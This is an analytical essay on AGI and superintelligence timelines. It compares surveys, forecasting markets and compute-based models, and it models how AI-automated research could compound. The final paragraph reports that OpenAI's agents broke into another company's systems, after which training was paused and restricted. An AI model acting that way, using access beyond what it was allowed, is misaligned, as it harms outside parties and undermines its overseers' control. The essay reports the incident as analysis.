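Making the date depend on the panel's own opinion helps because no scientific body decides whether AGI exists, but it also changes what people are forecasting. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks her colleagues will argue about it for three years should answer 2048. The Forecasting Research Institute has already revised one report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out an error in how it presented a question that asked for a prediction about the panel's judgement.

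The institute's title announces that the panel had updated its timelines, but the change it measured was in AI's expected impact, and it reported no earlier AGI date for comparison. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. These are the average levels that people expected AI to reach by 2040:

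| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are modest. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters changed most and nearly caught up with the experts. Their most common choice went from a "technology of the decade" in the first round to a "technology of the century" in the eighth.

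The panel's groups differed more on a nearer milestone. The institute asked when AI would be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that when experts and superforecasters disagreed in an earlier round, the experts usually expected more progress. Knowing a lot about AI therefore doesn't consistently lead to earlier or later forecasts.

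All three groups seem to have predicted too late a date for this milestone. When the round opened, the longest tasks that AI could do at an 80% success rate took a person 1.5 hours. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the round closed. If task length at the 80% rate doubled every 3.6 months, as it did at the 50% rate, it reached eight hours around October 2026. This rough extrapolation would put the milestone within six months of the experts' forecast and more than three years before the date they gave.

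### Whether scaling current methods will be enough

For the presidential panel on the future of AI research of AAAI (2025), the scientific society behind the American 20-year roadmap, 24 experienced researchers studied 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The society also surveyed 475 people, 67% from universities and 53% from North America, according to The Decoder. TechSpot reports that 76% of them thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that more computing power and data would turn current approaches into AGI.

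The question did not ask when AGI would arrive, although the answer is often quoted as a forecast that AGI is far away. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one new idea, and expects that idea in 2029, would belong to the 76%, as would one who thinks AGI will take a century. A single survey also cannot support TechSpot's description of scepticism as "growing".

The meaning of "scaling current approaches" is also unclear. Since 2024, companies have improved their models partly by training them on problems with checkable answers. Some researchers would count this as scaling, while others would call it the new idea that was missing. The survey doesn't distinguish between these views, so later progress doesn't clearly prove the 76% right or wrong.

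The panel's claims about the weaknesses of AI systems are easier to test. The panel said that these systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a human kind of memory for past events. Planning has since improved faster than the other two. By November 2026, leading models could complete software tasks that take a person a week, which requires a good deal of planning, but memory and continual learning remain recognised problems.

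Van der Weij writes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a forum post about the survey, that only 19% of respondents worked for companies, and that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. People who don't work towards AGI may see its obstacles more clearly than those who do, but they may also know less about the unpublished methods that companies are using to overcome them.

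### How the milestones turned out

Grace and colleagues' milestones are specific enough to compare with what AI can do at the end of 2026:

| Milestone | Asked in | Even-chance year | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent but untrained person | 2016 | 2024 | Met at about the expected time |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Met by ChatGPT in late 2022 |
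| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet met |
| Build a payment website from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Met |
| Wire a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet met |
| Research and write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference | 2023 | 2042 | Unclear |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | The proofs are good enough; devising the theorems is less certain |
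| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem | 2023 | 2050 | Met |

The forecast for the last milestone was the furthest off. The researchers' example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward, and they expected it to take 27 years. Three years later, in November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. It was one of many results from that period. "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. The milestone allows no human help once the AI has its list of problems, so some of these results may not strictly meet it, but with 24 years still to go, the forecast looks much too late.

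Experts surveyed more recently were only slightly better prepared. Sarma and colleagues report that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. AI solved one about a year later, not in the late 2030s. That doesn't refute a 30% forecast, but experts in the same field with the same information had disagreed widely.

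The respondents also got the order of milestones wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, and to produce a respectable machine-learning paper eight years before it could do so. AI solved such a problem within three years. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category of answer was computing and mathematics. The researchers may have judged tasks by how hard people find them, but whether a computer could check the answer mattered more for AI.

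By contrast, AI has been slower than expected at physical work. The date that the 2016 survey gave for truck driving is weeks away, and the head of a Chinese self-driving company said in 2026 that AI still drove far worse than people. Respondents were far too late on mathematics and late on writing, but have so far been somewhat early on driving, so a reader can't correct these surveys by moving every date earlier. Japan's experts were also too late on natural dialogue, which arrived more than five years before they expected it.

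If AGI means strong performance at cognitive tasks, the record is a reason to expect it earlier than the surveys suggest. But the AI Impacts definition requires machines to be better at every task, so the forecast date depends on the task that takes them longest to master. That could be plumbing or choosing a worthwhile research question, which models still do badly. Quick progress in mathematics is little evidence of when machines will master either one.

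One-year forecasts have done better. At the start of 2025, AI Digest invited people to predict that year's AI progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their predictions with the outcome. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters as a group were about right on benchmark scores, but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

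The same forecasters gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Their accurate forecasts for 2025 are some reason to trust that date, but many of them probably took part because they already expected rapid progress. Extending a benchmark's trend by twelve months is also much easier than predicting abilities that no benchmark measures, and someone who expected AGI in 2045 could have made the same forecasts for 2025.

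### What RAND's review concludes about each method

Sarma and colleagues compare surveys with the other main methods of predicting when AGI will arrive. They find surveys useful for showing the range of opinion and how it changes, but doubt the dates that surveys produce. There is no evidence on whether AI researchers' knowledge of the field or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for predicting an event that has never happened. The review also cites an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, which found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

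They have a mixed view of forecasting sites and prediction markets. Both react to news within days, and Metaculus has a good record on questions that resolve quickly. For AGI, each site needs a test that someone can apply, which tends to make the target narrower and the forecast date earlier. Few people will tie up real money in a bet for twenty years, and a wealthy participant with shares in AI companies could move a thinly traded market.

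Compute-based models estimate when developers will have enough computing power to build AGI. Their assumptions are explicit, so critics can dispute them one at a time, which is harder with a survey. But small changes to uncertain inputs, such as how much computation a human brain performs, can move the result by decades. Nobody has systematically repeated or stress-tested the most influential models. Different models also produce very different dates. Grace and colleagues list medians from 2052, for a model based on comparisons with biology, to beyond 3000, for one based on the rate of new insights.

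The review ends up rating kinds of evidence for their robustness, by which it means consistency and independence:

| Evidence | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High |
| Investment by companies | High |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High |
| Continued gains from larger models | Medium |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low |

The wording effects and missed milestones strongly support the low rating for specific dates. The high rating for investment is more doubtful. Sarma and colleagues themselves point out that the companies spending the most also make the boldest claims, and that each may be spending mainly out of fear that a rival will reach AGI first. If so, large budgets are better evidence of that fear than of when AGI will come.

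### Why so many dates fall in the 2030s

In 2020 the Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 2070. It moved to about 2033 by early 2026 and to 2030 later that year. The best-known compute-based model gave about 2050 when it first appeared in 2020, and versions with newer data give about 2030. RAND Europe's paper on the geopolitics of AGI gives 2030 to 2040, or earlier.

Forecasts have moved earlier partly because developers increased computing power and improved their algorithms faster than the early models had assumed, and because AI passed tests that people had expected it to fail for years. The narrower targets on forecasting sites also lead to earlier dates. Estimates in the broad surveys have moved earlier too, but not as far as the 2030s.

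Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift is more convincing because it appears across "multiple independent forecasting approaches". How much more convincing depends on how independent the approaches are. If three methods are each typically wrong by nine years and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by about five years. If all three make the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it, and their agreement makes the error look more credible.

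The methods overlap, so a mistaken idea could easily spread through all of them. Metaculus users can read the surveys and the compute-based models before they forecast. The models and the people who extrapolate trends use much of the same data on computing power, and everybody reacts to the same product launches. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, paid for the AI Impacts surveys and commissioned the best-known compute-based model. That model's author, Ajeya Cotra, is acknowledged in both the AI Impacts paper and the RAND review. None of this suggests that anyone adjusted a result, and the researchers in the surveys were mostly outside this circle.

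The review partly acknowledges this when it warns that forecasters and laboratories share "social networks and incentives", which can produce "correlated errors". It also supports its case with "an independent European policy assessment reviewing the same evidence". That assessment is the RAND Europe paper, which comes from the same organisation as the review and interprets the same forecasts, so it hardly counts as an additional forecast.

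*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters, because a group's average can move when different people join. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project all moved their dates later during 2025. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. Because they work together and discuss the same evidence, their changes should count as roughly one update.

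## Whether AI capability compounds, and how fast

The Chinese 2049 report puts 19 years between the first AGI prototypes and ASI. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, puts about one year between them. In both, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. The speed of that process depends mainly on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder. The central estimates suggest that its contribution would grow faster if AI did all the research. But they assume that computing power doesn't limit progress, and allowing for a modest limit can reverse the result.

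### Where the growth comes from

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence (ASI) in *From AGI to ASI*. ShanghaiTech's discussion note draws on this report, which first appeared in June 2026. They call a system AGI if it matches the median person at most cognitive tasks. To count as ASI, it must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a problem with 2010 technology, and finish in about a tenth of the time.

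| Route | How it could lead to ASI | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data | How much ability each increase buys |
| New methods | Researchers replace or greatly change today's large pretrained networks | Nobody can predict such a change |
| Groups of agents | Many AGI systems divide up work and achieve more together than any could alone | How well large groups of AI systems cooperate |
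| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up research on AI | Whether the gains explode, fade or do something in between |

AI can progress by several routes at once, but only recursive improvement involves feedback by definition. Scaling can continue for years without feedback. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on computing power grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third. Multiplied together, these factors increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year, or ten billion times in a decade. Spending growth is the least durable of the three. At that rate, spending rises almost a hundredfold in five years, which investors can't sustain for two decades unless AI earns the money back. Without spending growth, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year.

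Compute-based models use such growth rates to estimate when AGI will arrive, but nobody knows how much compute AGI requires to within a factor of a thousand. If it needs a thousand times today's effective compute, developers will reach that level in three years at tenfold annual growth and in five years at fourfold growth. If it needs a million times today's level, they will take six years at the faster rate and ten at the slower one.

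Deployed systems add to the growth because their useful output can help train the next model. This works best where a computer can check the output. When a model trains on its own unfiltered text, its performance can level off or get worse. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says the supply of new human text won't support even the present pace of progress after 2028. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Generated data could make up for the shortage of human text quickly in programming but more slowly in biology, where a laboratory has to run the experiment. For robots, the Chinese report's data flywheel can speed up only as fast as companies put robots to work.

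Groups of AI agents could matter very soon after AGI because there could be so many of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that AI uses roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a working day. That is enough tokens for the daily work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. If AI could do expert-level research with the same number of tokens per task, a single company would have far more labour than the group of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI. But 20 million researchers would duplicate one another's work, and some problems have to be solved in sequence. Genewein and colleagues add that groups of AI agents now gain mostly from working in parallel and very little from specialising, though specialisation is much of what makes human organisations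 effective.

Quantum computing is not among the four routes, and the case for including it is weak. Its largest known advantages are on problems with special structure. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which an AI system proved in November 2026, implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Chinese report also forecasts fault-tolerant quantum computers only in 2049.

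### A simple feedback model

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of computers. Let R be all the research effort so far, and suppose that S = R^r. The exponent r is the return to research: if r is 1.2, doubling the total effort raises S by a factor of about 2.3, and if r is 0.8, by about 1.7. Suppose also that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to S. The time for each doubling of S then follows in four steps:

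1. To double S, total effort R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), since raising that factor to the power r gives 2.
2. The next doubling starts from an R that is already 2^(1/r) times as large and multiplies it by the same factor again. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research.
3. AI now works twice as fast as it did at the same point in the previous doubling.
4. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

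At r = 1 the two effects cancel. At r = 1.2 each doubling is about 11% shorter than the one before, and at r = 0.8 it is about 19% longer. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the rest go like this:

| Doubling of S | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.3 | 12 | 10.7 |
| Third | 17.0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Fifth | 24.0 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Tenth | 57.1 | 12 | 4.2 |
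| Time for all ten | 24.6 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. Whether the gap is six years or almost 25 depends on a difference in r that looks small and would be hard to detect in the first two or three years.

For r = 1.2, the shrinking steps add up to just over nine years, so the model also has the absurd consequence that S doubles infinitely often in that time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He argues that the generation time would prevent it. This is the time it takes to go once round the loop and put an improved system to work on the next one. S can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and training a leading model can take three months or more. In the example, the thirteenth doubling takes three months.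 It starts almost seven years in, when the software is already 4,096 times better than at the beginning.

If each generation of AI takes a fixed time to produce the next, capability can't become infinite by any date, but it could still grow explosively because each generation could improve on the last by a larger factor. Ord shows that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity at any date. So proving that a mathematical singularity is impossible wouldn't show that AI progress will stay manageable.

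He also points out that models of this kind usually describe an explosion of labour. S measures how many researchers a company can run, and having a thousand times as many human-level systems differs from having one system that is a thousand times more able. The thousandfold increase in number would meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI if the systems cooperated well. It might not meet the standard in the Chinese report, which expects ASI to make discoveries that would take people decades.

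### Estimates of the return to research

Economists estimate r by comparing the growth of research effort in a field with the improvement it produced. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill did this for three areas of AI and got central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, which means progress would accelerate. The ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value are much wider: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

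*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its default value of r, about 1.25, from earlier work by Erdil and colleagues. It allows the parameter behind r to vary by about a factor of ten, enough to put r well below 1 or far above it.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. Google DeepMind's safety researchers, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), call the evidence inconclusive but think developers should prepare for the possibility. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, since neither paper claims that r is known to be above 1.

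Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would speed up if r were about 1.4, the average of the three central estimates. Better software alone now halves the computing power needed to train a given model roughly every 4.5 months. They find that if AI took over all the research, each further halving would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

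The simpler model gives 82% for the same r. The difference comes from the estimates' odd implication that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that doubling researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, because people duplicate each other's work. If it exactly doubled the pace, the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years, so the oddity affects the result less than it affects confidence in the data.

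There are better reasons to doubt these estimates. In the years they cover, computing power grew along with research effort, and some software improvements, such as the transformer, work well only on very large models. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore be a return to hardware, which would make the estimates of r too high. The estimates also leave out most gains from better tools and from training after the initial stage, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill used the number of paper authors to estimate the number of researchers, which could make their estimate too high or too low.

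### Compute, experiments and physical work

The simple model assumes that research needs only thought, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, training AI systems to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if better software doesn't let those experiments run on much less computing power.

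A small change to the model can turn acceleration into slowdown. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses labour's share of spending on research in general, about 70% in American data, to estimate how much of the output depends on thinking. Research speed then grows as S^0.7, and each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 0.7) times as long as the last. For r = 1.2, each doubling now takes 10% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1.43, and the average estimate of r is just below that.

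This version holds the number of computers fixed, which is too pessimistic while companies keep buying more. But the 70% figure comes from research in general, and AI research may depend more on equipment. The formula also lets very fast thinking always partly make up for scarce computers, whereas a laboratory may have to wait for an experiment to finish.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can substitute for computing power in AI research. In their main model, the two substitute easily, so an intelligence explosion could go ahead without more computers. In a second model, where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, more labour achieves almost nothing without more computing power. Both models use the same data, and which result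 holds depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that some such predictions already succeed, but consider the question open.

People can be the bottleneck too. If AI makes 80% of the work a hundred times faster and people still do the other 20% at the old speed, the whole job goes less than five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a case in which the company's engineers couldn't keep up with reviewing code once AI was writing most of it.

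Physical work slows the loop most. An AI system can rewrite a training program in minutes, but a chip factory takes years to build, and chemical reactions also take time to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to set off an "industrial explosion", a sustained speed-up in how fast industry expands, but software can go through many rounds of improvement before the first new factory opens. ASI could therefore arrive before the industrial growth if it needs only better software, but if it needs robots or new kinds of hardware, the time it takes to build factories will limit how soon it arrives.

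Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and ASI, each with something that might offset it:

| Bottleneck | What could offset it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Data that AI generates through simulation, search or practice |
| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient models |
| Large pretrained neural networks turn out not to be enough | New methods, which AI may help to find |
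| Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out | More AI researchers, and better ones |
| AI can't form new concepts from raw data | Large groups of agents, or learning from the physical world |
| Nobody can test superhuman systems well enough to keep improving them | AI that helps to design and run the tests |
| Companies or governments slow development on purpose | Commercial pressure and rivalry between countries |

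The fifth resembles the Chinese report's claim that AGI needs a body. Genewein and colleagues ask what a language model would do if its training text stopped before Newton, and think it very unlikely that it would arrive at general relativity. If AI can only recombine human concepts, it may have to learn new ones from the physical world, no faster than experiments can be run. They present this as a hypothesis, though, and it concerns reaching ASI rather than AGI. They also think that large groups of AI systems could exceed human level even if no single system could.

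Testing may be the more immediate problem. A self-improving system needs a way to test which changes are improvements, and a computer can't check good judgement the way it checks a proof. An automated test that is slightly wrong could also make the system very good at the wrong thing, and faster self-improvement would leave people less time to notice.

### What laboratories measured in 2025 and 2026

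The length of software tasks that AI can complete used to double every seven months, and by November 2026 it was doubling every 3.6 months. Feedback would produce a speed-up like this, but so would higher spending or the new training methods that companies introduced from 2024. Task length is also not the same as S, because going from a week's work to two weeks' may take more or less than one doubling of the underlying software.

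More direct evidence comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Anthropic's paper both measure how much research work AI does, and Chan and colleagues add a later figure from Anthropic:

| Measure | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code at Anthropic that Claude wrote | A few per cent in early 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines, not their value |
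| Code per engineer at Anthropic | Eight times the 2024 level by spring 2026 | Anthropic thinks it almost certainly overstates the gain |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026; 26% in August | Leaves out how much the work mattered |
| How much faster Claude could make a small training program | About 3 times in May 2025; 52 times in April 2026 | People set the goal and the test |
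| AI labour at OpenAI's research division | 3.1 days for each human working day in August 2026 | A day of AI work may achieve less than a day of human work |

For comparison, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program four times faster. OpenAI also says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

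In Anthropic's most ambitious test, groups of Claude agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and an idea that works only in small experiments doesn't improve the next model.

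None of this shows how much faster AI is improving overall. In a March 2026 poll, the typical Anthropic researcher reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Yet Anthropic put the speed-up of its overall research and development at "well short of" double, according to a July note from METR. Both can be true if progress also depends heavily on computing power. The METR note's guess is that overall progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required productivity gain at about 5 times, or about 8 times under the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic's own estimate implies something like 40 times.

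People who study the question closely disagree by more than a factor of ten about how much a faster researcher speeds up AI progress. This effect is a large part of what r and the compute limits are meant to capture. If Anthropic is right, feedback was still weak in 2026 even though AI was writing most of the code, whereas the METR note's view would mean the company was already close to doubling its pace.

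Polls are a poor way to measure productivity. In 2025, some developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better method. Bravansky and Mahamud gave everyone the same task, speeding up a program that adapts a model to a new use, and randomly assigned them an older or a newer Claude model. Participants using the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using Opus 4.6 did in eight. A 1.8-fold speedup from one change of model is large, but the study was a pilot with a single task, whose result can be checked by timing the program.

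AI has made less progress at deciding what to do. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had its Claude models suggest a better next step. A second model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

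Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work lead to a similar conclusion. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the first round, in October, gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leading models averaged 65% of the marks, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In Hong's November round, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 82%, still short of the standard for employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious weakness in a system that has to judge its own improvements.

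Epoch AI's staff study AI trends and don't build models, so their tasks include little of the engineering at which AI is strongest. Systems that would fail Epoch AI's test might still speed up a laboratory's work a great deal. Anthropic argues as much, on the grounds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that brilliant ideas are rare. This argument is plausible for the next few years but less convincing for the whole distance to ASI, because Genewein and colleagues think even AGI will require additions to today's methods, such as continual learning.

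Outside researchers mostly conclude that they can't tell whether AI capability will compound, or how fast. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds existing evidence insufficient to forecast automated research, and warns that an explosion in capability may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. In a July 2026 note on a paper that two of its researchers co-wrote, METR lists ways an acceleration could fizzle out. One is that AI becomes excellent at AI research without improving as much at anything else. METR doesn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of work on self-improving AI, adds that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one come sooner. To show that capability compounds, a laboratory would have to measure several generations in a row and publish the results.

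### What a gap of 19 years or one year requires

The feedback model can show what each exercise has to assume. Suppose ASI takes ten doublings of software after AGI, and the first takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume. Ten is only an illustration, since nobody knows the distance. These are the returns to research that would produce each gap:

| Gap between AGI and ASI | Where it comes from | r |
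|---|---|---|
| 19 years | Chinese 2049 report | 0.7 |
| 3 years 9 months | Steady progress with no acceleration | 1.0 |
| 2 years 4 months | Metaculus users, counting from weakly general AI | 1.2 |
| 1 year | *AI 2027* | 3.0 |

An r of 0.7 is below all three central estimates, though two of the ranges extend down to about that level. On these assumptions, weak feedback alone would not produce the Chinese report's timeline, because even steady progress would reach ASI in under four years. For that timeline to hold, research would have to get harder much faster than AI improved.

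Its contributors could also defend 19 years by arguing that ASI is much further from AGI than ten doublings. If each doubling took a steady 4.5 months, about 50 would fit into 19 years, making software around a million billion times more efficient, or 15 factors of ten. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency can rise by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before it reaches a limit, so ASI would have to lie close to the top of that range.

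A slower start is easier to believe. The 4.5-month figure comes from years in which companies were adding computers very fast, and progress might begin more slowly without that growth. If the first doubling took 12 months, labour had a weight of 0.7, and r (the return to research) were 1.2, the gap would be almost 16 years. That is close to the Chinese report's figure, and most people in the debate would accept that value of r. Dependence on robots would lengthen the gap further.

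*AI 2027* needs an r of 3 if research starts at today's pace, which is well above the central estimates and near the top of the highest range. In the scenario, however, research starts faster, because AI takes over programming at a leading American company early in 2027 and speeds up research before it can do all of it. With an r of about 1.4, ten doublings fit into a year if the first takes two and a half months. That requires the company to be working a little under twice as fast as now when the feedback begins, which is not an extreme assumption for a company with millions of AI researchers.

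The harder assumption to defend is that nothing else slows progress. By the tenth doubling, the software would have to become twice as good in about two weeks, which would be impossible if every improvement required a three-month training run. Developers would need to keep upgrading the same model and to learn from small, quick experiments what works in large ones. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, the scenario fails on this point whatever the value of r.

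If getting from AGI to ASI takes 20 doublings instead of ten, the r that fits *AI 2027* barely changes, because the later doublings take hardly any time. The r that fits the Chinese report rises from 0.7 to 0.9. A forecaster who thinks ASI is very far beyond AGI therefore has a reason to find a 19-year gap more plausible. But if she also expects strong feedback, the distance gives her little reason to doubt a one-year gap.

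The difference between 19 years and one is partly due to different starting points. The Chinese report's 19 years begin in 2030, with prototypes that can't yet improve themselves. Counting from partial self-evolution in 2035, which is closer to where the feedback begins in *AI 2027*, gives 14 years.

People could also create a long gap on purpose. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes Thomas Larsen, who worked on both the plan and *AI 2027*, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". His group still thinks development is on the fast path, so the 2040 date is a policy goal and isn't evidence of weaker feedback.

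OpenAI's experience that summer suggests that such a delay would be hard to enforce. After its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and in August it restricted work on the most capable one, Astra. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the week after the restriction, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models.
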